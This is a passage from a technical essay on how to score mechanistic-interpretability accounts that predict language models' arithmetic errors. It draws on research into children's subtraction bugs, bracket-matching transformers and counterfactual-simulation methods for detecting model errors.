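*P*(*x*) × *P*(error | *x*) × *P*(*k* | error, *x*)

The first factor is the mix of sums in the test, which the researcher chooses. The second is the error rate on each kind of sum. Comparing these rates shows which kinds of sum produce more errors, and the size of each rate shows how often errors occur. The third shows which wrong answer appears.

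An account can be right about how many errors occur, where they occur or how large they are, and wrong about the other two. A forecast that assigns every sum the network's average error rate gets the total right but doesn't predict which sums will go wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix account gives a reason to expect errors of 10 in GPT-J, but doesn't predict which sums will produce them. The noisy-carry formula identifies where Qwen3-4B's errors are concentrated but still seems to underestimate how many there are. A single score for all three parts would not show which one was wrong.

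### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Let *p*ᵢ be the observed share of errors of kind *i*, and *q*ᵢ the share that an account predicted. Two measures of the difference are common:

Total variation distance = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

Kullback–Leibler divergence = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

The *total variation distance*, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of errors that would have to change kind for the two distributions to match. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is also 0 for a perfect match but has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the account gave zero probability to a kind of error that occurred. It equals the gap between the account's average log score and the best average any forecast could have achieved on the same errors.

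GPT-J's errors in two-digit addition make a convenient example. The table compares them with three forecasts, all invented for illustration.

| | 10 too low | 10 too high | Anything else | Total variation | Kullback–Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 45.7% | 27.9% | 26.4% | – | – |
| Only dropped carries | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.54 | Infinite |
| Mostly errors of 10, in both directions | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.17 | 0.13 |
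| Equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The last forecast scores best, although it isn't based on any idea about GPT-J. It does well because the third category lumps together every other mistake. Suppose "anything else" consists of 98 equally common kinds of error, and we score all 100 kinds separately. The equal-shares forecast then gives 1% to each kind, and its total variation distance rises from 0.12 to 0.72. The forecast of errors of 10 stays at 0.17 if it spreads its remaining 10% evenly. The choice of categories can therefore determine which account scores best, so researchers have to make it before they see the errors.

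Small samples also inflate both measures. Suppose an account correctly predicts that errors fall equally into ten kinds. With only 20 errors, the observed shares will be uneven by chance, and the total variation distance will average about 0.26. With 2,000 errors, it will average about 0.03. A distance of 0.2 could therefore be excellent or poor, depending on the number of errors.

### Why a good fit can be weak evidence

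When an account predicts a curve, researchers usually sort the inputs into bins, calculate the error rate in each bin, and report *R*². If *r*ᵢ is the observed rate in bin *i*, *f*ᵢ the predicted rate and *r̄* the average observed rate, then

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*r*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ)² / Σ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)²

A value of 0 is no better than predicting the average everywhere.

Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, criticise psychologists for treating a close fit as support for a theory with free parameters. Readers also need to know how flexible the theory is, how variable the data are, and how likely other outcomes were. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, argues that a good fit is persuasive only if the theory could plausibly have failed the test.

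The noisy-carry account partly meets this requirement, because its only parameter, σ, can't move the peaks in the error curve. Errors in Qwen3-4B could have peaked elsewhere, and the account did fail on multiplication. The *R*² of 0.80 is therefore decent evidence that addition errors cluster near whole numbers, but much weaker evidence that noise causes them, because other accounts would predict peaks in the same places.

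Hypothetical error rates for ten equal bins show how weak this is. The step rule, a crude alternative, assumes one fitted error rate in the two bins next to whole numbers and no errors in the other eight.

| Part of the carry potential after the decimal point | Observed | Noise curve, σ = 0.05 | Step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 and 0.9–1 | 20% | 19.5% | 20% |
| 0.1–0.2 and 0.8–0.9 | 4% | 0.4% | 0% |
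| Each of the six bins from 0.2 to 0.8 | 1% | Practically 0% | 0% |
| *R*² | – | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The two accounts describe quite different mechanisms, but *R*² barely distinguishes them. The strongest evidence against the noise formula comes from the six middle bins. With 1,000 sums in each bin, the network makes 60 errors there, while the formula predicts fewer than one. Those errors must have some other cause, but they lower *R*² by only about 0.01, because the measure squares the differences and the tall peaks dominate. A log score, which treats every sum separately, would penalise the formula heavily for them.

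### Reweighting the lookahead rule

Baeumel and colleagues calculated that a model following the lookahead rule gets the first digit right in 97.4% of sums of two numbers. This figure depends on the mix of sums, the first factor in the formula above. They treated the 19 possible sums of two digits, 0 to 18, as equally likely, so a sum of 9 comes up one time in 19. But ten pairs of digits sum to 9, and only one pair sums to 0. The recalculations from here on are this reference's own.

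With random digits, a column sums to 9 in 10% of cases. The rule gets half of those wrong, so its accuracy should be 95%. The same reasoning applies when a model adds *k* numbers, for *k* up to ten. The last digit of a sum of random digits is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and the rule's answer is a guess when that digit is one of the highest *k* − 1. This happens in (*k* − 1)/10 of cases, so the expected accuracy is 1 − (*k* − 1)/20.

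| Numbers added | Accuracy in the paper | Accuracy with random digits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 75% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 55% |

In sums of four three-digit numbers, the first digit of the answer is nearly always the thousands digit, so the rule depends on the hundreds column. The test numbers ran from 100 to 899, which limits their hundreds digits to 1–8, but this changes the 85% by only a tenth of a percentage point.

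The assumption that the model guesses at random affects the predicted accuracy more than the weights do. Baeumel and colleagues treat the rule's accuracy as an upper bound, but a model that looks one column ahead can exceed it by always assuming that no carry arrives when two digits sum to 9. That assumption is right 55% of the time, which raises overall accuracy to 95.5%.

Guessing well helps far more when there are four numbers to add. Suppose the hundreds digits sum to 17. Only a carry of 3 from the tens would change the thousands digit, and that happens in about 4% of sums, so the model should ignore it. If they sum to 19, any carry changes the thousands digit, and there is a carry about 96% of the time. Only sums ending in 8 leave real doubt. A model that always picks the likelier option gets the first digit right in about 94% of sums, compared with 85% for the coin toss. A model could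 therefore easily beat the supposed upper bound without looking further ahead. In the February version of the paper, Baeumel and colleagues report that Gemma-7B, given one worked example, got the hundreds digit right in about 91% of sums of four numbers. That is well above 85%, but a model with a lookahead of one could reach it by guessing sensibly.

This defence is weaker for sums of two numbers. Gemma-2 9B got 98.8% of first digits right without a worked example and 99.2% with one. The test included only sums below 1,000, which makes carries into the hundreds slightly rarer. This raises the best possible accuracy for a model that ignores the units to about 96.1%, if all eligible pairs were equally likely. In 5,000 sums, such a model would make nearly 200 errors even with the best guesses, while Gemma-2 9B made 60 without a worked example.

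### A test that allows for any way of guessing

Two of the five sets of three-digit sums allow a sharper test because their tens digits always add up to 9. The units produce a carry in one set, as in 246 + 155, but not in the other, as in 256 + 142. Suppose a model doesn't use the units digits, and the digits it does use follow the same distribution in both sets. It will then write a carry in the same share *g* of sums in each set, so its accuracy is *g* where there is a carry and 1 − *g* where there isn't. These two accuracies add up to 1 whether the model writes the carry at random, always or never. Other kinds of mistakes can only lower the total.

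| Model | Correct when a carry arrives | Correct when none arrives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.48 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.68 | 0.75 | 1.43 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.94 | 0.80 | 1.74 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.81 | 0.86 | 1.67 |

Each set contains 100 sums, so the standard error of a total is between 0.05 and 0.07. All four totals are much too high to be due to chance, so these models evidently use some information about the units. Mistral, for example, writes the carry in 77% of the sums that need it and in 29% of those that don't.

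The paper doesn't report matching the hundreds and tens digits between the two sets, so that assumption may not hold. If these digits differ between the sets, a model can use the difference to guess, but the total still can't exceed 1 plus the total variation distance between the two sets' visible digits. One likely difference involves sums whose hundreds digits also add to 9, such as 546 + 453 = 999. A carry would push the answer past 999, so these sums can appear only in the set without carries. If the hundreds digits are otherwise random, these sums would make up 22% of that set, and the limit would be 1.22. Every model in the table also exceeds this higher limit.

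The test also counts against the paper's suggestion that Gemma-2 9B does well on cascades because it tends to write the carry when unsure. If this tendency alone explained its 94% accuracy when a carry arrives, it would be right only 6% of the time when none does, but it was right 80% of the time.

The errors still fall mostly where the rule predicts. All 52 of Mistral's hundreds-digit errors in the five sets are in the two sets where the tens digits sum to 9, as are 57 of 64 for Gemma-2 2B, 26 of 27 for Gemma-2 9B and 33 of 35 for Gemma-7B. The rule predicts an even split between these two sets. The total variation distance from that prediction is 0.06 for Mistral and about 0.1 for Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-7B, whereas errors spread evenly over all five sets would be 0.60 away. Gemma-2 9B is at 0.28 because most of its errors are in the set without carries. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is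 infinite for every model except Mistral, because the others made a few errors on sums where the rule predicts none.

The rule predicts well where errors occur in these sets, but it overestimates how often. It predicts that models will get 50% of the sums in the two hard sets wrong, but the observed error rates range from 6% to 32%. A milder claim would fit better: models use the units column less reliably than the tens column. The probes can't rule this out, because they didn't test for the carry. The milder claim also fits the finding by Wang and colleagues that different attention heads handle carries of different lengths.

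The noisy-carry account makes a similar claim and also predicts a rate. Assuming random units digits and σ = 0.05, the value fitted to Qwen3-4B on much longer sums, it predicts 68% correct when a carry arrives and 76% when none does. Gemma-2 2B scored 68% and 75%. The match may be luck, because nothing in the account explains why two different models should have the same σ. For any σ, the account predicts that sums without a carry should be easier, because they are further on average from a whole number, but Gemma-2 9B scored 14 points lower on them.

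Mistral's error rates on the five sets imply that it should get about 2.7% of the hundreds digits wrong on random sums below 1,000, but it got 6.0% wrong. For Gemma-2 2B, the implied rate is 4.7% and the observed rate is 7.8%. Either the sums in the sets were easier than typical sums of the same kinds, or many of these models' errors on random sums are unrelated to a 9 in the tens column. Breaking down the 5,000 random sums by column total would show which explanation is right.

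The sum-to-1 test isn't possible for the six-digit sums, because none of those sets contains sums where the hundreds digits add up to 9 without an incoming carry. Llama-3 70B's score of 48% on the critical digit could come from random guessing about whether to add the carry, or from a strong bias toward leaving it out combined with occasional use of the lower digits. No published reply to the paper seems to have raised any of these points.

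### Predicted errors in children's subtraction

Psychologists studying children's arithmetic faced the same scoring problem in the late 1970s, and in some ways they reported their results more fully. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton proposed in 1978 that many wrong answers in school subtraction come from children following a procedure with a small fault, which they called a *bug*. VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, explains that identifying a bug lets us predict a child's wrong answers, while the usual diagnosis, that she hasn't mastered some skill, only lets us predict which problems she will get wrong. If we know that a child can't borrow across a zero, we can predict that she will get 305 − 117 wrong and 315 − 117 right. If we know that she has the bug called Borrow-Across-Zero, in which she skips the zero and borrows from the digit to its left, we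 can predict that she will answer 98 to the first problem instead of 188.

Burton's diagnostic program, Debuggy, searched thousands of children's tests for bugs, which resulted in a long catalogue. Brown and VanLehn called the catalogue an "extensional, ad hoc theory of bugs" because it explains errors by combining items from a list that the researchers had drawn up from errors. *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples* (VanLehn, 1985) treats bugs as a notation for errors, not an explanation of them. Bie and colleagues' classes of misalignment and close-carry errors also largely describe errors rather than explain them.

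In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) tried to derive the catalogue. They wrote correct subtraction as a small set of rules and deleted one rule at a time, to represent something a child had not learned or had forgotten. The damaged procedure often reaches a step it can't carry out, which they called an *impasse*. Children at an impasse don't simply stop, so Brown and VanLehn applied one of a short list of general repairs, such as skipping the step, giving up on the problem, or doing the same thing to a different digit. Finally, they rejected repairs that broke an obvious convention, for example by leaving a gap in the middle of the answer.

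The correct answer to 305 − 109 is 196, but a child who hasn't learned to borrow from zero gets stuck when she tries to take 1 from the 0 in the tens column. If she skips that step, she gets 206. If she takes the 1 from the 3 instead, she gets 106. Both answers come from known bugs. In the theory, impasses and repairs are independent, so anyone who adds a repair to explain one awkward bug must also accept the errors it predicts at every other impasse. This limits the flexibility that Roberts and Pashler worried about, because each added repair makes new predictions that could be false.

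The theory generated 33 procedures, one of which was correct subtraction. Brown and VanLehn compared the rest with the 89 bugs they had observed.

| Outcome | Number of bugs |
|---|---|
| Predicted and seen | 21 |
| Predicted and not yet seen | 10 |
| Predicted, but too absurd for any child in the experts' opinion | 1 |
| Seen and not predicted | 68 |

Children had shown about two-thirds of the bugs the theory predicted, but the theory accounted for only 24% of the bugs observed. Brown and VanLehn called the shortfall "rather severe". The percentage depends on how one counts bugs, since VanLehn's later papers give 76 observed bugs instead of 89.

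The category of absurd bugs is useful because, without it, a program that generated every possible procedure would predict every bug and look perfect. Brown and VanLehn therefore asked experts to identify procedures that no child would ever follow, and counted it against the theory if it produced one. It produced one, which borrows correctly, even across zeros, but subtracts only the units column.

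When Brown and VanLehn first tested the theory in September 1979, 16 of the procedures it generated were known bugs. They had chosen the rules and repairs partly by trying alternatives on a computer and keeping those that matched the catalogue, so these 16 matches were fitted. They report that by December researchers had found six more of the predicted bugs in children's work. (The paper gives the total as 22 in one place, which matches this sum, and 21 in another.) For these six, the theory predicted exact wrong answers in advance, which nobody has yet done for a neural network's arithmetic. Knowing what to look for may have helped the researchers find them, but a bug has to reproduce a child's answers on a whole test, so they are unlikely to have found one by wishful thinking.

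Brown and VanLehn could have raised their theory's coverage to 43 bugs, nearly half of the catalogue, by allowing the procedure to break down under any of nine extra conditions, such as a 1 or a 0 as the top digit. They didn't adopt this extension because they had picked the nine conditions to fit the data and didn't know how many absurd bugs it would also generate.

Repair theory is mainly about which wrong answers exist. To predict how often each occurs, Brown and VanLehn suggested multiplying the probability of the impasse by the probability of the repair. They didn't expect to test this rigorously, since only about a dozen bugs were common enough for a reliable comparison. They noticed that three repairs seemed to be the most common across a variety of impasses, as would be expected if the choice of repair were independent of the impasse, but they called the observation informal.

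### What to report with an error prediction

Predictions of a network's errors would be much easier to judge if researchers published a short form before the test. The table is an example of such a form for the lookahead rule, filled in as it might have been before anyone tested Mistral-7B.

| Item | Entry for the lookahead rule |
|---|---|
| Model and prompt | Mistral-7B, no worked example, answer only |
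| Test sums and their weights | All pairs of numbers from 100 to 899 with a sum below 1,000, equally likely |
| Evidence used, and anything fitted to errors | Probes on sums of two numbers; nothing fitted |
| Where errors fall | Sums whose tens digits add up to 9 |
| How often | 50% of those sums, and 0.5% of all others |
| Which wrong answer | Hundreds digit wrong by 1, other digits correct |
| Baseline to beat | Only sums with a carry cascade are hard |
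| What would count as failure | An error rate outside 43–57% on 200 sums whose tens digits add up to 9 |

The form should include the prompt because the prompt can change the error rate several-fold. Gemma 2 2B got about 1% of three-digit additions wrong in the study that trained probes to detect errors, but it got the hundreds digit wrong in 7.8% of Baeumel and colleagues' random sums. Supposedly safe sums have a predicted error rate of 0.5% rather than zero so that a single unexpected error doesn't make the log score infinite. The range for failure would contain 95% of results if the true rate were 50%.

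After the test, researchers should publish the number of errors behind each rate and the model's answers to every sum, so that others can regroup the answers. They should score location, rate and wrong answers separately, and report the baseline's score next to the account's. It is also worth counting, as in repair theory, how many predicted kinds of error appeared, how many didn't, and how many kinds appeared that the account hadn't predicted.

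## Whether arithmetic is too easy a test

Researchers who study how networks add numbers mostly hope to learn something about other tasks. The argument is that an account of a network's mechanism predicted errors on sums nobody had run, so people who know a network's mechanism can predict its behaviour on untested inputs. This would include tasks where nobody can check the answers, such as advice on a policy whose effects will take decades to appear. No arithmetic study makes the whole argument, but Quirke and Barez describe the carry cascade as a case where "the model is not safe to use" and suggest that insights like theirs may matter for AI safety.

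On the strict count, only one study supports the starting point. Extending the conclusion to untested inputs in general requires two further assumptions: that the prediction depended on knowing the mechanism, and that other behaviours also have mechanisms that researchers can find and describe. Extending it to tasks that nobody can check also requires assuming that the answer key wasn't what made arithmetic predictable. If someone who had never looked inside the network could have predicted the same errors, the first assumption is false, and the argument fails even for tasks that can be checked.

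### What arithmetic makes easy

Everyone knows how to add, so researchers have few hypotheses to choose from. Before Quirke and Barez interpreted their network's attention heads, they listed the steps that any correct method of addition must include, and they then had to match three heads to that short list. The list also led them to expect that the network would master single-column sums before carries, and it did. Nobody could write such a list for questions about international law, one of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. When Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) needed a mechanism for MMLU in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, the only one they could use was choosing a letter from a list of options, which all the questions require.

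Researchers can also list every input and sort them by difficulty before running any. For example, Bolton and colleagues ran all 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers. Nobody can list all the medical questions a chatbot might receive, and those questions have no column sums to rank them by. Everyone agrees that 302 is the wrong answer to 147 + 255, but two lawyers can disagree about whether a summary of a contract is misleading.

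Finally, many of the networks studied are small or must answer in a single forward pass. Nikankin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both tested only answers that fit in one token. A current model may write thousands of tokens of working before it answers, and an explanation of one pass covers only one step of that process. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes existing interpretability benchmarks as rudimentary or synthetic and includes arithmetic among its examples.

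### The task-only baseline

Someone who understands column addition, and knows only that a model writes its answers from left to right, would expect 147 + 255 to be harder for it than 147 + 293, and sums with longer runs of 9s to be harder still. With careful thought, they would also expect the model to have trouble with 256 + 142 = 398, even though it involves no carrying.

This baseline sorts Baeumel and colleagues' five sets of three-digit sums exactly as the lookahead rule does. The rule beats only a cruder baseline that treats carries as the only difficulty. A person who adds with pencil and paper, and who also knows that Llama-3 writes three digits per token, would expect the model's difficulties to move to the boundary between tokens, where they appeared in the six-digit test. Both strict advance predictions were right about where errors fall, but that person could have made much the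 same predictions.

The baseline ranks sums from easy to hard, and an account of the lookahead adds the point in that ranking where failures begin. In the table, when the lookahead is too short to determine whether a carry will arrive, a network with a lookahead of one guesses, while a network with a lookahead of two follows Quirke and Barez's pseudocode and assumes there is no carry.

| Sum | Columns to the right that the first digit depends on | Lookahead of one | Lookahead of two |
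|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 = 440 | 1 | Right | Right |
| 45 + 55 = 100 | 2 | Unsure | Right |
| 147 + 255 = 402 | 2 | Unsure | Right |
| 445 + 555 = 1000 | 3 | Unsure | Wrong |

In long additions, a network with a lookahead of *L* can't determine a carry if the next *L* columns all sum to 9. With random digits, this happens with probability 1/10ᴸ, so the network can't determine the carry for 10% of digits with a lookahead of one, 1% with two, and 0.1% with three. The baseline gives the same ranking for all three networks.

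A researcher can also find the cut-off in minutes without studying the network's internals, by running a hundred sums with a single 9, a hundred with two 9s in a row, and so on. The cut-off therefore counts as a prediction from the mechanism only if researchers derived it before anyone ran such sums. Baeumel and colleagues did derive one from their probes, but the models sometimes used the units column, so the real cut-off is less sharp than the rule implies.

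The baseline also misses some errors. The column sums give no reason to expect misalignment, the most common error that Bie and colleagues found in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, or "runaway" answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct answer and sometimes thousands of digits long. Knowing the tokenizer helps predict misalignment. Gemini and Gemma models usually shifted a number by one digit, while GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 favoured a shift of three, in each case the usual length of a token. But Bie and colleagues made this connection after seeing the errors. A fair comparison therefore has to specify what the baseline forecaster knows (the rules of addition, the order in which the model writes digits, the tokenizer), because each piece of knowledge makes the baseline harder to beat.

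### Exact wrong answers without looking inside

The most detailed error predictions in this area come from a study that didn't examine any internals. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers to find the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. The inputs went up to a million and were written as digits in a chosen base. Although the best model in base 10 got 84.7% of random pairs right, it had learned only 13 of the greatest common divisors from 1 to 100: 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100.

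When the correct answer wasn't on this list, the model gave the largest number on the list that divides it. It did so almost without exception:

| Correct answer | Model's answer | Share of pairs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 100% |
| 12 | 4 | 100% |
| 15 | 5 | 100% |
| 30 | 10 | 100% |
| 32 | 16 | 99.9% |

The rule also explains the model's accuracy. Two random numbers have a greatest common divisor of *k* with probability 6/(π²*k*²). Adding these probabilities for the 13 values the model learned gives 84.3%, close to the accuracy Charton observed. Small divisors are common, so the model can get most pairs right while failing on 87 of the first 100 possible answers.

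Charton suggests that the model uses the last few digits of each number, which in base 10 are enough to test for divisibility by 2, by 5 and by their products. In base 2 it learned only powers of 2, and in base 31 only 1 and 31. Someone who remembers the school tests for divisibility could have guessed much of this, so the task-only baseline is strong here as well. It is again weaker at predicting the cut-off. Charton's proposal that models use only the last two digits correctly implies that a model in base 420 learns to recognise multiples of 16 but not of 32. However, the base 10 model also recognises multiples of 16, which requires the last four digits.

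Charton's study isn't among the 27 in the tally. It would count as a fitted account based on behaviour, because he derived the rules from the model's answers. The rules predict the model's exact wrong answer for nearly every pair, which no account based on internals has done. Someone could therefore predict a network's arithmetic errors very accurately while knowing almost nothing about its internals.

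The rules broke down when Charton changed the training data. He trained a base-10 model on pairs in which every greatest common divisor from 1 to 100 appeared equally often. Its accuracy on random pairs was 81% at one point, 6% after another 300,000 training examples, and 4% after 300,000 more. The model still grouped pairs by their shared factors of 2 and 5, but the answer it gave for each group kept changing. For pairs that shared neither factor, the answer was 1, then 11 or 19, then 73, then 7. About 61% of random pairs have a greatest common divisor of 1, so accuracy jumped whenever this group's answer was 1. A base-1000 model trained this way eventually gave 18 different answers for the same group, none of them more than 13% of the time.

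An account of how these models sort their inputs could have been correct without predicting any of their answers. Predicting an answer requires understanding the last step of the computation as well as the middle.

### What makes arithmetic a demanding test

A failed prediction about arithmetic is hard to explain away. If an account implies that a model will give a user subtly bad advice, and the advice looks fine, the account's defenders can say that the flaw is hard to see. They can't say that if the account implies an answer of 302 and the model answers 402. They can still add to the account to make it fit, as Baeumel and colleagues did when a model wrote 391 where their rule gave 301, but readers can see the addition.

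Rare errors make accounts difficult to score, but they are also harder to predict, so each correct prediction is more impressive. If a network gets 1% of its sums wrong, ten sums picked at random will usually include no errors. An account that lists ten sums the network will get wrong and is right about five has done fifty times better than chance.

When two mechanisms both give correct answers, those answers can't show which one a network uses. For example, fully trained networks that use the clock method for modular addition give the same answers as those that use the pizza method. To tell the mechanisms apart from behaviour alone, researchers need errors or inputs unlike those in training.

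Errors may also come from the messier parts of a network. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing behaviours that a model performs consistently well, because these are more likely to have crisp mechanisms. That is sensible advice for understanding a computation, but it also means that the errors in a half-learned skill, such as Mistral-7B's addition, are harder to account for than most behaviours in published interpretability research.

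### Outputs without an answer key

Predicting a model's output doesn't require knowing the right answer. Zhang and colleagues score a circuit against the model's own choice, and they need the correct answer only to divide the inputs into successes and errors. Researchers could compare predicted and actual outputs in the same way for legal advice or moral judgements, and would need an answer key only to identify errors.

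Even when researchers can't tell whether a model's answer is correct, they can check a prediction of that answer by running the model. But they lose an easy way to find the informative inputs. In arithmetic, these are the inputs the model gets wrong, because an account that merely solves the task mispredicts the model's output on them. When answers can't be checked, researchers could instead use inputs on which the account and a simple baseline predict different outputs. The problem is harder when nobody can run the input, for example to find out what a model would do with actual control of a power grid, because then the prediction itself goes untested.

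Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, predicted outputs on inputs for which the training data didn't settle the right answer. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Either of two rules gave the right answer on every training string. One accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to nest properly. The rules disagree on strings such as `())(`, which has two of each bracket but doesn't nest properly.

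All 270 models got at least 99% of familiar strings right, but they split into groups on the new ones. Most followed one of the two rules, while a few one-layer models used only the first bracket, a shortcut they didn't apply to familiar strings. Li and colleagues called nesting the correct rule so that they could measure accuracy, but counting brackets isn't a mistake by the standard of the models' training.

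The researchers used only a model's attention on familiar strings to predict which rule it would apply to new ones. Models with heads that tracked unmatched closing brackets usually applied the nesting rule. The researchers then disabled the attention patterns to test whether they caused this behaviour. Disabling the patterns in one type of head made models worse at nesting, as expected. Disabling them in the more common type made models better at it, so those heads had been hindering the rule that their presence predicted.

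The study clearly shows internals predicting behaviour on new inputs, but it doesn't support the claim that the prediction depends on knowing the mechanism, because an attention head can be a reliable sign of a rule without helping to carry it out. The study also gives a reason to distrust ablations on familiar inputs, which accounts of arithmetic rely on heavily. Disabling the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and this effect was only weakly correlated (0.24) with the effect on new strings.

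### When accounts meet new inputs outside arithmetic

An account of a mechanism simplifies the network, and a simplification that works on familiar inputs can fail on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the attention that finds the opening bracket a closing bracket must match, reducing its representations to four dimensions. This changed almost none of the network's predictions on familiar arrangements of brackets. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original network remained almost perfect, but the simplified one often gave different answers.

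They compared errors on strings with deeper nesting than in training, where the network got about 75% of closing brackets right. When it went wrong at shallow depths, it typically attended two levels too high or too low, and so did a version simplified to eight dimensions. Beyond a depth of ten, the two patterns of errors diverged, so the simplified version could explain the network's failures only at familiar depths.

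Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models that complete computer code. The gap was largest for the most algorithmic predictions, such as closing a bracket or repeating an earlier name, and smaller for spaces and standard keywords. Simplifying one attention head left only 75% of the repeated names unchanged in Java, which the models were trained on, and as few as 61% in other programming languages. This counts against the idea that arithmetic is an easy test, since simplified accounts seem to extend least well to exact computation.

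A prediction based on the well-known circuit for completing names in GPT-2 small failed. According to its discoverers, the circuit finds the names in a sentence, removes any that appear twice, and outputs the one that remains. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote prompts that repeat both names. In one, Mary and John go to a store, Mary is happy, and John gives a drink to someone, who should be Mary. The described method should fail here because it would remove both names, but GPT-2 still preferred Mary about 89% of the time.

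The circuit did better than GPT-2 and was almost always right, but this was a side effect of the test. Ablating everything outside the circuit had removed the information that Mary also appeared twice, and removing it led the circuit to the right name. The written description of the mechanism implied failure, the circuit almost always succeeded, and GPT-2 was in between. Anyone who wants to predict errors from a mechanism has to decide whether to base the prediction on the written description or on the circuit.

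A single task may also involve several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual methods return one circuit per task and so assume that a model handles every example the same way. When the researchers mixed two tasks that a model handles differently, the methods merged both into one circuit. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each name-completion prompt and found that they cluster by prompt format. An explanation based on one phrasing may therefore not hold for another. Three-digit sums in a fixed format largely avoid this problem.

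There has been at least one striking success. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. Certain attention heads attend to the previous line break, which helps the model count the characters since then. The researchers noticed that in files recording changes to code, the same heads also attend to the symbol `@@`. They inserted `@@` into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line. This drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the next one, which it had previously given a probability of 79%.

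They also tried 180 other pairs of characters in the same places. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. The few that disrupted it were mostly connected with code, and disruption tended to be greater when a pair diverted more of the heads' attention. Nobody would predict from the task alone that `@@` affects the model's line-break prediction, so predictions based on the mechanism clearly beat the task-only baseline. However, the main test used only one passage, and counting characters is close to arithmetic.

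### Causal mechanisms under distribution shift

Huang and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. They asked whether known mechanisms can reveal when Llama-3 8B is wrong on prompts unlike those that researchers used to find the mechanisms. Their best method is *counterfactual simulation*. On the price questions that Wu and colleagues studied, it copies the activations that hold one of the model's two price checks from a new question into several questions that the model has already answered correctly. If the outputs change as the known mechanism implies, the model probably computed the check properly, and its answer to the new question is probably right.

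The table compares this method with the model's confidence and with a probe on the last token of the prompt, using one kind of change from each of the five tasks. The last three columns show how often each method ranked a right answer above a wrong one; guessing would score 50%. The confidence column uses the best of four settings.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
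|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits, new currency format | 96% → 91% | 63% | 63% | 86% |
| Name completion, another language | 98% → 83% | 77% | 61% | 99.7% |
| Factual recall, new worked examples | 90% → 78% | 74% | 86% | 93% |
| MMLU, distracting text | 65% → 55% | 77% | 69% | 81% |
| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 74% | 65% | 77% |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes tested, and it improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. The probe's score shows why new inputs matter, since it fell from 96% on familiar price questions to 63% when the currency format changed.

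The advantage on each task is more informative than the average. For prices and names, where researchers know the mechanism well, predicting from the mechanism beats the better alternative by more than 20 points. For the other three tasks in the table, where they know only part of the mechanism, the advantage is 7, 4 and 3 points. This pattern is consistent with prediction from mechanisms working best on tasks that resemble arithmetic. The method also depends on knowing what the answers look like. On the price questions, a simpler version that compared the first few words of the output scored only 62%.

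Huang and colleagues describe this as prediction, but the model has to process each question before the method can judge the answer. Under the scheme for arithmetic accounts, the method therefore detects errors rather than predicting them. It also doesn't identify which wrong answer the model will give. The results support using mechanisms to monitor a model more than using them to forecast its behaviour.

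Štefánik and colleagues are running a harder test, a competition on olympiad mathematics with models that write out long chains of reasoning. Entrants receive a problem that a model solved and judge whether it would also solve most variants, such as the same triangle problem with different side lengths. On a sample from one eight-billion-parameter model, a simple probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures varied by 7.5 and 10 points, so the probe may be barely better than chance. The private test will have about 240 cases from only 30 problems, which will make small differences between entries hard to detect. As in arithmetic, the correct answers are known, because a short program computes the answer to each variant.

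### What success and failure are each worth

If arithmetic is easier than other tasks, failure there should count against the general claim more than success counts for it. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose you give the general claim a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, an account with good causal support should predict arithmetic errors 90% of the time. If it is false, such an account might still predict them 60% of the time, because arithmetic has known algorithms and an answer key. A success multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises your confidence from 50% to 60%. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, which lowers your confidence to 20%.

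The asymmetry depends on arithmetic being easier, and the evidence on that is mixed. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that mechanisms are most useful on well-understood symbolic tasks, while Friedman and colleagues found that simplified accounts extend worst to exact computation. Arithmetic may also be unusual, since few other tasks depend so much on where a tokenizer splits a string, and a failure caused by the split would be weak evidence about how a model handles legal advice.

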